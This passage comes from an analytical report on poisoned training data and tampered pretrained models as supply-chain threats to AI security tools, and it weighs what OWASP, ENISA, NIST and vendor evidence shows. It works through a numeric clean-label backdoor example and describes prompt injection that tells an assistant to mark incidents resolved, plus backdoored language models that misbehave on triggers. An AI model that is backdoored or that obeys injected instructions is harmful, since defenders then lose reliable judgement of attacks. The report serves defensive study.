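# Poisoned training data and tampered pretrained models as threats to AI cyber defence tools

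## How AI security tools come to depend on outside data and models

Data poisoning and model tampering are attacks that reach an artificial intelligence (AI) system through its suppliers. The attacker corrupts the examples the system learns from or the ready-made model its makers build on, and the damage passes to users through the finished product. These attacks concern security teams because the teams now rely on defensive AI tools, meaning software that uses a trained model to detect, triage or investigate cyberattacks, or to find flaws in code. Few organisations make every component of such a tool in-house.

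Several kinds of tool fit this description. A malware classifier decides whether a file is malicious, usually before the file runs. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) calls such classifiers a frequent first line of defence for end users. A network intrusion detector monitors traffic and raises an alert when a connection resembles an attack. Researchers have worked on machine-learning versions of these detectors for at least 35 years, according to *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026). Email filters score incoming messages for signs of phishing or fraud. Code scanners search source code for exploitable flaws. Established products such as CodeQL and Semgrep use hand-written rules, and scanners increasingly use trained models. Language-model assistants help analysts with the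 alerts that the other tools produce, for example by summarising them or drafting an incident report.

AI security tools learn from examples, and they need so many that their makers rely on outside sources. Severi and colleagues say a satisfactory malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. It must also be trained on enough of the world's harmless software, in all its versions and builds, to avoid false alarms. The training data also goes out of date. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day, a volume that has pushed vendors from manual analysis towards pipelines that automatically collect files, extract their features and retrain the model. Analysts cannot check that many files by hand, so most enter the pipeline without human review.

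### A malware classifier and the verdicts it learns from

Developers of malware classifiers usually start with a threat feed, a stream of suspicious files, addresses or reports that security organisations share. Much of this material passes through VirusTotal, a website that scans each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus products. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that ordinary users can submit files there, while privileged users and subscribers to its data feeds can obtain the files and the verdicts on them. An attacker can therefore make a file available to people who build detectors by uploading it as an ordinary user.

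Vendors generally keep their training data private, but a public family of datasets called EMBER shows in detail how such a chain works. The security company Endgame released the original in 2018 as a benchmark for malware detection research. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe building a much larger successor in *EMBER2024*. Each day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, they identified files first uploaded to VirusTotal that day and retrieved the antivirus verdicts within 24 hours. They retrieved the verdicts again at least 90 days after the upload, because antivirus companies update their products and a later scan may give a different result.

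Joyce and colleagues labelled files by counting how many products flagged them. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if it was flagged by at least five products with no known relationship, such as a shared engine or a common owner. They discarded everything in between, along with near-duplicates, and drew 50,500 files for each of 64 weeks. A special set of hard cases brought the total to 3,238,315 files.

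A program then turned each file into up to 2,568 numbers, which record features including the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, the presence of certain strings and the details of its digital signature. The team used the first 52 weeks of data to train a classifier with LightGBM, an algorithm that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On data from the last 12 weeks, the classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. This score measures agreement with antivirus labels, so it could have been just as high if someone had corrupted the labels of the training and test files in the same way.

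Joyce and colleagues also documented how often a first verdict can mislead. They collected 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first and that enough products flagged a month or more later. A dataset builder who relied on the first scan would have filed all of them as harmless. Waiting repairs such errors only where the antivirus companies eventually notice the file, though it does make an attacker's work harder: under the EMBER2024 rules, a malicious file passes for harmless only if some 70 products still miss it after a month. Other datasets present a lower hurdle. Yang and colleagues give the Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge as an example of one whose labels come from a single vendor. (Tampering with shared verdicts has also happened outside the laboratory.)

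EMBER is a research benchmark, so it doesn't show how any particular vendor trains its tools. But more than 600 publications have cited the original dataset, and researchers have tested many of their poisoning attacks on EMBER data. Severi and colleagues describe a similar commercial pipeline. Companies get files from platforms where anyone can submit them and a pool of antivirus engines labels them, sometimes add a small set of vetted files of their own, and train on the combined data. Two members of that team worked at the security company FireEye, which makes the description somewhat more credible, though outsiders cannot check it against a vendor's records.

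### A security assistant and the models beneath it

Makers of language-model assistants use outside models as well as outside data, because training a capable language model from scratch is expensive. They generally start with a pretrained model, one that another organisation has already trained. The download is essentially a file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. They then adapt the model, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

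Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B is a well-documented example of a security model built from an outside model and outside data. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, began with Llama 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights that Meta had trained and released. To teach it about security, they ran a web crawler that followed links from a list of starting addresses, and added purpose-built scrapers for sources they knew to be good. The crawl collected over 4 tebibytes of raw material, far more than anyone could inspect, and software reduced it to just under 25 gibibytes of text, about 0.6% of the original.

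The filter that selected pages about cybersecurity was itself a small model, trained on 26,000 documents labelled by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google's model therefore indirectly influenced which pages entered the training data. Because the filter judged relevance rather than accuracy, it could accept a well-written page of false security advice. The team removed duplicates and personal information, gave extra weight to good material on attackers' methods, and then trained Llama further on about 5.1 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

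Later models build on this one. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant made from it, partly with machine-generated training examples. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that writes out its reasoning before answering, made by fine-tuning the base model on about two million examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 2026 report gives the size of the base model's security training data as 8 billion tokens, while the original account gives 5.1 billion. The discrepancy may well be innocent, but it shows how hard it is to establish exactly what went into a model, even when its makers publish detailed reports.

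Cisco distributes these models through Hugging Face, the best-known public site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. A company that downloads one and fine-tunes it on its own incident tickets gets an assistant that depends on Meta's training data, pages written by strangers, Gemini's output and Cisco's care. Nothing in Cisco's reports suggests that anyone tampered with any of this, but the reports show how many parties could have. Tampering could have practical consequences, since Kassianik and colleagues report pilots in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, where the model summarises alerts, builds incident timelines and drafts reports.

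Developers commonly build security models on other organisations' pretrained models. Weerawardhena and colleagues list Primus, built on Llama; Lily-Cybersecurity, built on a model from the French company Mistral; and DeepHat, built on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) describe a family of small code-scanning models built on IBM's Granite 4.0 models. They search a code repository for the files containing a given type of flaw. The models were kept small partly so that companies could run them on their own machines, since sending proprietary source code to an outside service is itself a supply-chain risk. That is a sound reason, but a company that runs the models locally still relies on someone else's weights.

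Datasets and models often lack provenance, a verifiable record of who made them, from what, and whether they have changed since. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains why their ancestry is hard to establish. A publisher can falsify the documentation, strip the metadata, or describe a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch. Rival companies' models also share so many design elements that the configuration file does not establish a model's ancestry. When something goes wrong, responders may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the model they use, in its parent or in the fine-tuning.

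### Poisoned data, tampered weights and malicious files

An attacker can exploit these dependencies by three routes, which require different access and cause different damage. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses essentially this definition. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computers and may only have to upload files to a threat feed or publish a doctored dataset on a site such as Zenodo or Kaggle. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* gives publishing such a dataset as a way to reach an intrusion detector. MITRE's *Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, notes that organisations often hire outside services to label private datasets, and an attacker can alter the labels at those services.

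In model tampering, an attacker changes a trained model's weights directly or replaces the model, without needing to touch the training data. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a widely used list of risks from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, mentions ROME, a technique for editing what a language model has learned without retraining it. A less conspicuous method is to tamper with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, often of the type called LoRA, that users add to a pretrained model to change its behaviour. Reading the weights does little to reveal tampering, because they are only numbers and contain no readable description of the malicious behaviour.

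Either method can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance, called a trigger. For example, a backdoored malware classifier might work normally on every file except those containing a particular string. Backdoors are attractive to attackers because buyers who test the product on ordinary samples will see nothing unusual.

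A malicious model file causes an ordinary computer intrusion by running the attacker's code when someone loads it, whatever the model's weights do. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* traces the problem to unsafe file formats such as Python's pickle, which can store instructions alongside data, and to scripts bundled with a model. MITRE's *Model* notes that loading a model often requires running some saved code. NIST's term "model poisoning" covers both changed parameters and malicious code that a supplier adds to a model, but defenders have good reason to distinguish them. After a malicious file has run, the weights may be sound and the detector as accurate as ever, while the attacker has a foothold on the machine that runs it and perhaps on that machine's network.

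Poisoned data and tampered weights, by contrast, cause the tool to make wrong decisions. The obvious harm is a missed attack, in which the tool classifies malware or hostile traffic as harmless. *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, by Yang and colleagues, also describes the reverse, which it calls defamation: the detector learns to flag legitimate software, which harms the software's developer and users. Enough false alarms hide the real ones or lead staff to switch the tool off. With a language-model assistant, the harm may be wrong advice, such as a summary that plays down a serious alert or a recommendation to leave a flaw unpatched.

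### How a few files can shift a score

A small invented example shows how poisoned data does this. Suppose a vendor trains a toy detector on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files and looks at only two features. One is code that encrypts a user's documents, which 400 of the malicious files contain, and also 50 of the harmless ones, mostly backup programs. The other is the copyright notice of an obscure font, which happens to sit in one file of each group. The detector gives each feature a number of points,

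points = log₂ (malicious files with the feature ÷ harmless files with the feature),

then adds up the points for the features that a file contains and blocks the file if the total is above zero. The encrypting code earns log₂(400 ÷ 50) = 3 points. The font notice earns log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0, as it should, because it has no bearing on whether a file is dangerous.

Now an attacker pastes the notice into 15 ransomware files, alters them until antivirus products miss them, and uploads them to the feed. They enter the training set labelled "harmless". With these additions, 65 files with that label contain encrypting code and 16 contain the notice, so the code's score drops to about 2.62 points and the notice's score falls to log₂(1 ÷ 16) = −4.

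| | Before | After 15 mislabelled files | After 15 correctly labelled files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting code | +3 | +2.62 | +3 |
| Font notice | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Ransomware with the notice | +3, blocked | −1.38, allowed | −1, allowed |
| Ransomware without the notice | +3, blocked | +2.62, blocked | +3, blocked |

From fifteen files, less than 1% of its training set, the detector has learned to treat a meaningless notice as a sign of safety, which makes the notice a trigger. Seven files would have been enough. The detector still blocks ransomware that lacks the notice, and because hardly any ordinary files contain it, the change would barely affect the results of a routine accuracy test.

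The last column of the table describes clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned samples carry correct labels, so checking the labels does not expose the attack. The attacker uploads 15 harmless programs that contain the notice. Every antivirus product correctly passes them, and the notice still falls to −4. Severi and colleagues consider this the realistic case for commercial malware classifiers, since an attacker does not control the engines that assign the labels. Defamation uses the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. Suppose a string from a competitor's product is as rare and neutral as the notice was. If 15 harmless files containing that string enter the training set labelled as malicious, the string rises to +4 and the detector begins to block the product.

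Real detectors are harder to manipulate than this one because they weigh thousands of features together, and their makers can limit the influence of features that occur in only a few files. But Severi and colleagues describe the same mechanism in real classifiers, where poisoned samples have the most influence in regions with few genuine examples or where the model already has little confidence.

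### Evasion and prompt injection

Defensive AI tools face two other attacks that the press and even some technical writing confuse with poisoning. One is evasion, which means disguising an input so that a sound model misjudges it. In the example, the attacker would leave the training data alone and rewrite the ransomware until the detector no longer recognised its encrypting code. The model is what its maker intended, but it has a blind spot. Severi and colleagues note that a backdoor takes more effort to set up but can then be used for many different pieces of malware, whereas evasion works on one sample at a time. Poisoning and evasion overlap in backdoor attacks, because the attacker must also put the trigger into the malware. NIST therefore observes that these attacks require control over both the training data and the data the model is later given.

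Prompt injection is the corresponding problem for language models. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an instruction in a server log to mark the incident as resolved. If the assistant follows it, the analyst gets bad advice even though nobody has tampered with the model's weights or training data. The same text on a web page can be used for prompt injection if an assistant reads the page while answering a question, or for data poisoning if a crawler collects the page and a developer trains a model on it. The effects of poisoning can persist in every copy of the model long after the page is gone.

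### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence on poisoning and tampering comes in several forms, and none can replace the others. Threat reports and risk lists record what experienced people consider plausible, and they can explain very well how an attack would proceed. But a technique may appear in all of them without anyone having used it against a defender. Theoretical results are more exact. Under stated assumptions about the model and the attacker, a theorem may show how many poisoned samples are enough, or that no test of a certain type can find a backdoor. Whether a commercial product meets those assumptions has to be checked empirically.

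Most figures on poisoning attacks come from controlled experiments. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the attacker's trigger for which the model produces the output the attacker wants. A high rate is good evidence that a given amount of poisoned data in the training set changes a given model's output. In many experiments, however, the researchers add the poisoned data themselves, so the rate is little evidence of whether a vendor's checks would have kept it out.

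Scans of public repositories examine files that people have actually uploaded. They are better at finding malicious model files than tampered weights, because attack code leaves traces that a scanner can recognise, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Incident reports come closest to showing that an attack took place, but they cover only what victims noticed and chose to disclose. Even when an investigator finds that an intruder reached a company's model store, the model still has to be tested, ideally against a clean copy, to learn whether the intrusion impaired its output.

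A filter that stops every known attack in tests may still fail against one designed to evade it. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice.

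## What threat reports and the OWASP list say, and what they rest on

Many security teams first learn of these threats from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list that OWASP publishes for people who build software on large language models (LLMs). Others read about them in public agencies' threat reports, official guidance or security vendors' surveys. These documents often mix counted incidents, researchers' demonstrations and professional opinion, so readers have to separate them to judge how strong a claim is.

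A claim in these sources may not apply to a particular defensive AI tool. The OWASP list covers applications built on language models, including security assistants and any code scanners that use these models. It does not cover malware classifiers, such as the one Joyce and colleagues trained, or most network intrusion detectors.

### The 2025 entries on supply chains and poisoning

Supply-chain risks are third (LLM03) in the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. OWASP describes nine risks in that entry, and four of them have little to do with a corrupted model: software packages with known flaws, licences that restrict use, models no longer maintained, and supplier terms that allow training on customers' confidential data.

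The other five concern the model itself. A pretrained model may contain a backdoor that the hosting site's safety evaluation missed. Its documentation does not guarantee who made it, so an attacker can take over a supplier's account or open a lookalike one. A malicious adapter can compromise a sound model once a user attaches it. Attackers can also exploit shared services that merge models or convert them to another file format. Merged models have topped a popular leaderboard, and OWASP warns that merging can help an attacker get past reviews. Finally, an attacker can take apart a phone app that contains a model and repackage it with a tampered one.

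The category's breadth limits what its rank can show, because a practitioner who votes for "supply chain" may be thinking of an unpatched Python package just as easily as a backdoored adapter.

The entry also contains 13 scenarios, several of which OWASP presents as real events. One combines the first data breach at OpenAI, a counterfeit component of PyTorch (a toolkit for building models), and attacks on servers running Ray (a framework for managing AI computing). All three compromises involved ordinary software rather than model weights, and OWASP does not report that any model gave worse answers afterwards.

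OWASP labels other scenarios "actual attack" on weaker grounds. One is PoisonGPT, a model with directly edited weights that researchers at Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face. They then wrote an article about how they had done it. Another is the hijacking of a file-conversion service for models, which the AI security company HiddenLayer published as research. OWASP also calls the replacement of models inside 116 Android apps a "real attack", without identifying an attacker or a victim. These cases are good evidence that the techniques work, but not that criminals or spies use them.

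Most of the remaining scenarios are invented, including the ones closest to the tampering a security team would worry about. In one, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to score well on safety benchmarks but misbehave on narrowly chosen triggers. In another, an intruder at a supplier alters an adapter before customers receive it. In a third, a poisoned public dataset creates a backdoor that favours certain companies. OWASP names no known victim in any of them. None of the 13 scenarios involves a malware detector, an email filter or a security assistant.

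Others drop some of this caution when they retell the list. An article explaining the OWASP entry in SC Media, a trade publication, says that many developers are unknowingly deploying compromised components, but the entry contains no count to support "many".

OWASP recommends ten controls. Several are ordinary good practice with any supplier: vetting the company, rereading its terms and privacy policy when they change, patching old components, and keeping an inventory of software and licences. OWASP also advises buyers to accept models only from verifiable sources, check digital signatures and file hashes (short codes that change if the file changes), and test the model with their own attacks in the use they intend for it. It also recommends monitoring shared development environments and encrypting models that run on devices.

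OWASP acknowledges that some of this advice has limits. An attacker can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks, and OWASP describes anomaly detection and robustness tests for supplied models as emerging techniques. It recommends signatures and hashes to compensate for weak provenance. These can show that a file is the one its publisher signed, but a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the resulting model.

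OWASP gives poisoning its own entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which ranked fourth. The entry covers manipulation during pretraining, when a model learns from general text; during fine-tuning; and during embedding, which converts text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. OWASP names two techniques for getting bad material into a dataset. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes a web page after the dataset's maker has looked at it but before a later user downloads it. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot preserves the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it.

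OWASP says that its supply-chain and poisoning entries share some risks and that the supply-chain entry concentrates on suppliers. But the supply-chain entry also includes a poisoned dataset and directly edited weights, and the poisoning entry includes malicious model files, which can leave a model's judgement unchanged. Counting incidents by OWASP category therefore mixes attacks on a tool's judgement with attacks on the computer that runs it.

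The poisoning entry's five scenarios are all hypothetical. In one, an attacker spreads misinformation through biased training data, and in another, a competitor plants falsified documents. The most serious scenario for a security product is a backdoor that leads to bypassed authentication, stolen data or hidden commands. The entry's reading list has more substance. It includes laboratory experiments such as Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, a report by the security company JFrog on malicious models found on Hugging Face, and an account of how users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay. None of these concerns a cyber defence tool.

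### The 2026 edition and its incident count

OWASP released a new edition at the start of August 2026. Supply chain and poisoning each dropped one place, to LLM04 and LLM05 respectively. The table also shows their places in the first edition, which OWASP's *LLM05* entry on supply-chain vulnerabilities still shows.

| Edition | Supply chain | Poisoning | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5th | 3rd | Practitioners' judgement |
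| 2025 | 3rd | 4th | Practitioners' judgement |
| 2026 | 4th | 5th | Votes (three-quarters) and incident records (one-quarter) |

Supply chain overtook poisoning in OWASP's 2025 list, but the ranking used no incident data. The change of one place means very little, because OWASP has also redrawn the categories. The first edition had an entry for training data poisoning only, and the 2025 edition added the poisoning of models. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which sells application security testing, the new supply-chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure" and the poisoning entry has absorbed the subversion of fine-tuning. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* summarises the supply-chain risk as flaws in pretrained models, training data, plugins and other dependencies that carry over into whatever developers build on them.

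Both categories dropped in the 2026 list because "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an AI system too much freedom to act, rose from sixth to third. The list ranks risks against one another, so an entry can fall while the danger it describes stays the same or grows.

The important change is in the method, which Steve Wilson, who founded the list, explained to ReversingLabs, a company that sells software supply-chain security. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read them, which found that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories. Votes made up three-quarters of the final score and incidents one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the incident data to move an entry when it differed widely from the votes, but feared that if incidents counted for more, one noisy year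 could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

That is a defensible choice for a list meant to guide developers. It makes the ranks hard to use as evidence, however, because very different incident records can produce the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that the score were a weighted average of two ranks:

score = 0.75 × rank by votes + 0.25 × rank by incidents.

An entry that ranked fourth on both measures would score 4. So would an entry that ranked third in the vote and seventh in the incident records, since 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4. A reader who knows only that supply chain finished fourth could not tell these cases apart.

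OWASP's actual calculation was probably more complicated. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so this formula would give it a score of at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports full agreement between votes and incidents on it. If it ranked second on both, it would score 2 and finish ahead of prompt injection, but prompt injection finished first. OWASP may have combined vote totals instead of ranks, which would make a large lead in the vote count for more.

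Invicti and ReversingLabs compare votes with incidents for several entries, but neither says where supply chain or poisoning ranked on each measure. Invicti names prompt injection and misinformation as the two entries where votes and evidence differed sharply. This suggests that the two were closer for supply chain and poisoning, though it does not show how many incidents either category had.

The 7,714 "real LLM-related incidents" that Invicti presents as a check on what is going wrong in production probably include many weaknesses that never led to an attack. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws in particular software products, and researchers report many of these before anyone exploits them.

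The databases probably also cover some supply-chain problems better than others. A program that runs hidden code when it loads a model has a flaw that its maker can patch, and such flaws often receive a public record. A vendor that finds poisoned samples in its private training data has no comparable reason to file one. The quarter of OWASP's score that is based on incidents therefore probably reflects vulnerable packages and unsafe file loading better than it reflects models whose judgement has been corrupted.

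Commercial interests are also involved in the list. OWASP (2026) names the security companies F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors in its announcement of the new edition, and identifies Wilson as chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Practitioners at such companies see many systems and may well be the best-informed voters. But their companies also sell products to counter the risks on the list, which is one reason to want evidence from outside the vote.

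### What ENISA found about attacks on AI systems

Public agencies base their threat reports on incidents, which should give the reports an advantage. ENISA (2025), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 for its yearly *Threat Landscape*. In the press release, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, ENISA states that "Attacks on the AI supply chain are on the rise" but gives no figure for this.

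The report gives limited support for this. About 77% of the incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and about 18% were intrusions. Supply-chain risks make up 10.6% in one breakdown of threats, but that category covers attacks through suppliers in general. ENISA's section on AI describes a few cases and cites other people's reports, but it does not count attacks on AI supply chains or compare them with an earlier period.

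In one of these cases, attackers reportedly used "poisoned" machine-learning models and PyPI, the public registry of Python software, to distribute packages containing malware. ENISA cites a post by ReversingLabs, which sells protection against such packages. The word "poisoned" is misleading here because the attackers aimed to run malicious code on the machines of people who downloaded the files, and ENISA does not report any change in what the models had learned.

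Another case is the Rules File Backdoor, an attack that the company Pillar Security described. An attacker hides instructions in the configuration files that coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read, and the assistant may then write unsafe code. Despite its name, the attack is closer to prompt injection than to the backdoors discussed so far, because it doesn't change the model's weights or training data. ENISA also mentions "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers a software package under a name that an AI assistant has invented and waits for developers to install it. This attack exploits an ordinary mistake by the model and doesn't alter the model either.

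ENISA also discusses software flaws in AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It cites researchers' proofs of concept for attacks that subvert a model's intended function. Much more cautiously than the press release, ENISA judges that, on the public evidence, criminals and spies misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems.

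Another of ENISA's AI claims changed in a similar way. The body of the report cites a study by the security training company KnowBe4, which found that over 80% of phishing emails used AI to some extent. In the executive summary, this became a claim that AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of social engineering activity worldwide. That is a different claim, because social engineering also includes telephone fraud and other tricks. Readers who cite only the summary of a threat report are likely to miss such differences.

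In the report's chapter on method, ENISA warns that more reporting of a threat "does not necessarily reflect an increased tempo" and may show what interests the audience. Interest in AI grew enormously during the period, so a rising trend in reports may partly reflect that interest. The analysts also relied mainly on open sources, and they note that reports of cyberespionage typically appear between six months and more than four years after the event. Denial-of-service attacks and ransomware become visible almost at once, often because the attackers boast about them. A spy who had quietly altered a detector's training data would have good reason to keep silent, so this dataset would be a poor place to look for such an operation.

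ENISA's next edition (2026) covered the calendar year 2025, and Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) gives its total as 8,257 incidents. This is 69% more than in the previous edition, but the difference does not measure growth in attacks, because both editions include the first half of 2025 and the totals depend on what analysts collect. Denial-of-service attacks made up 51.3% of the newer set and unauthorised access 39.5%.

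The 2026 edition has chapters on cybercrime, state-linked groups, foreign information manipulation, hacktivists and vulnerabilities, but none on attacks against AI systems. Its summary mentions AI mainly as something attackers use. According to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*, ENISA observed criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists using AI, often in a supporting role. In *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*, the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare reports that ENISA again described AI as both a tool for attackers and a target.

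ENISA has stronger evidence of supply-chain attacks that do not involve AI, including compromised software libraries, code repositories and browser extensions. In one case, ransomware at a Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. This shows that an attack on one supplier can harm many customers, and a vendor of malware detectors also has many customers. But the Swedish attack disrupted personnel reporting systems, and the customers knew that something was wrong. A detector with a backdoor would keep working, so its customers might not notice the attack.

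The missing chapter might mean that ENISA's analysts found few attacks on AI systems, but it might equally result from the report's layout. The analysts arranged the report by type of attacker, so a poisoned model could belong in the chapter on criminals or the one on states. The two editions provide evidence that attackers distribute malware through AI-related software, but no counted case of an attacker weakening an AI defence by poisoning its data or changing its weights.

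### Taxonomies, official guidance and a vendor survey

Two reference works supply much of the vocabulary for this subject. One is NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the source of the previous section's definition of data poisoning. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Unlike most of these documents, it deals directly with defensive tools, listing spam filters, network intrusion detectors and malware classifiers among the systems on which researchers have studied poisoning. The sources it cites for these tools are research papers, which support the claim that the tools are vulnerable under experimental conditions but do not establish how often anyone has attacked one in use.

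MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes attack techniques so that defenders can refer to them by common names, and it groups several of the relevant ones under "AI Supply Chain Compromise". It also includes case studies of real incidents and researchers' exercises. One concerns manipulated files on VirusTotal, which many developers of malware classifiers rely on. That makes ATLAS more relevant to defenders than the OWASP list on this point. But the case studies are selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen. The number of techniques can't either, because it depends on how finely MITRE divides them.

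Government agencies turn this material into advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published guidance in October 2025 for organisations that develop or buy AI systems. The agency asks them where their training data comes from and points out that data from open sources raises additional questions about accuracy and security. It also notes that organisations often store training data in one place for efficient retrieval, so ordinary data security still matters. The guidance leaves organisations to decide which measures to prioritise.

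The Australian guidance refers readers to a joint publication on data security that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued in May 2025. That publication treats maliciously modified data as one of three main areas of risk, alongside the data supply chain and data drift, the gradual change in the data a model encounters. Drift can resemble an attack. If a malware classifier starts to miss new files, it may have learned from poisoned samples, or attackers may simply have moved on to new malware since it was last trained. Both agencies are offering expert opinion of a high standard on what organisations should guard against, and a recommendation can be sensible long before a record of incidents supports it.

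When five of these documents name the same threat, that does not amount to five independent observations of it, because the documents draw on one another and several trace back to the same small set of experiments and vendors' blog posts. The Australian agency links its risks to NIST's taxonomy and to ATLAS. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry cites ATLAS, and the 2026 edition has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and two from NIST. These links help a security manager who has to satisfy several standards at once.

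HiddenLayer, which sells products for protecting AI systems, reports that survey respondents named third-party service providers as the second most common source of attacks on AI, behind criminal hacking groups. These categories overlap, because a criminal group may get in through a service provider. A "service provider" could also be a cloud host or a chatbot company, so respondents who chose it may not have meant poisoned data or a tampered model.

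A company that had installed a backdoored model would probably not know it, and so could not report it in HiddenLayer's survey. HiddenLayer also benefits commercially if customers worry about their suppliers, so its result, though not necessarily false, is a weak substitute for an independent count. The survey is best read as evidence of what companies believe about their own exposure.

### Whether good defences explain the low counts

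Defenders who take these threats seriously can explain the shortage of recorded cases with an argument OWASP made in 2026, when it kept prompt injection at the top of its list despite few recorded incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argued that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this the "defense effect".

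The reasoning is sound in principle, because effective defences can keep the number of incidents low even when the threat is real. But the argument needs evidence that people have installed defences against this threat and that those defences work. Without such evidence, the same argument could be used to explain away a low count for any risk.

Even for prompt injection, it's a little odd to credit defence for the low count if Wilson is right. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that the field now regards prompt injection as unavoidable. OWASP could reply that the successful defences lie outside the model, for example in limits on what an assistant may do after someone has fooled it. Setting such limits is OWASP's main advice to developers. The reply is plausible, because a fooled assistant that causes no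 damage might never appear in an incident database.

It helps to set out what a count of incidents depends on. Roughly,

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that someone discloses.

The invented figures below describe three situations, each of which would leave two incidents on the public record.

| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Disclosed | Recorded |
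|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defences | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 40% | 2 |
| Poor detection | 1,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 40% | 2 |
| Few attackers | 10 | 100% | 50% | 40% | 2 |

Ten attacks succeed in the first situation and a thousand in the second. Ten also succeed in the third, but only because hardly anyone is trying. OWASP's argument assumes something like the first situation.

That assumption may be partly right for malicious model files, since scanners catch some of them. If a model hub removes such a file before anyone loads it, there may be no victim and no incident to report. But security companies have an incentive to publicise the files they find, so this type of attack should leave more public evidence than the others, even where defences succeed.

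In its 2025 entry, OWASP wrote that inspecting a model offers little assurance, that published models lack strong guarantees of provenance, and that techniques for detecting tampering were still emerging. This description suggests that the number of known cases of corrupted training data and altered weights is low because detection is poor, rather than because effective defences are widespread.

The low count may also mean that few attackers try this, an explanation that deserves equal attention. ENISA found that phishing accounted for about 60% of initial intrusions in its 2025 dataset, and an attacker who can get in with a convincing email has little need to spend months corrupting a supplier's model. An attacker who wants lasting access to many customers of the same security product has more reason to do so, but such attackers are likely to be fewer and more secretive, which would also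 keep the count low.

Vendors of defensive tools have some of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. A record of the suspicious samples they rejected from their training pipelines, and why, would help show whether attackers are trying. Checking models already in use for hidden behaviour would help show whether any attacks have succeeded undetected, provided the checks could find a well-made backdoor.

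## What theory says about how much poison is enough and whether it can be found

How many bad samples an attacker needs and whether any check could find the resulting backdoor are open questions. Both are partly mathematical, and researchers have proved results on each. The proofs are sound, but how well they apply to a security product depends on their assumptions.

### Poisoning as a problem inside a problem

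An attacker who poisons training data has only indirect control over the model. They choose some samples, the defender trains on everything, and the attack succeeds or fails in the finished model. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated this as one optimisation problem inside another. In general notation, the attacker is looking for

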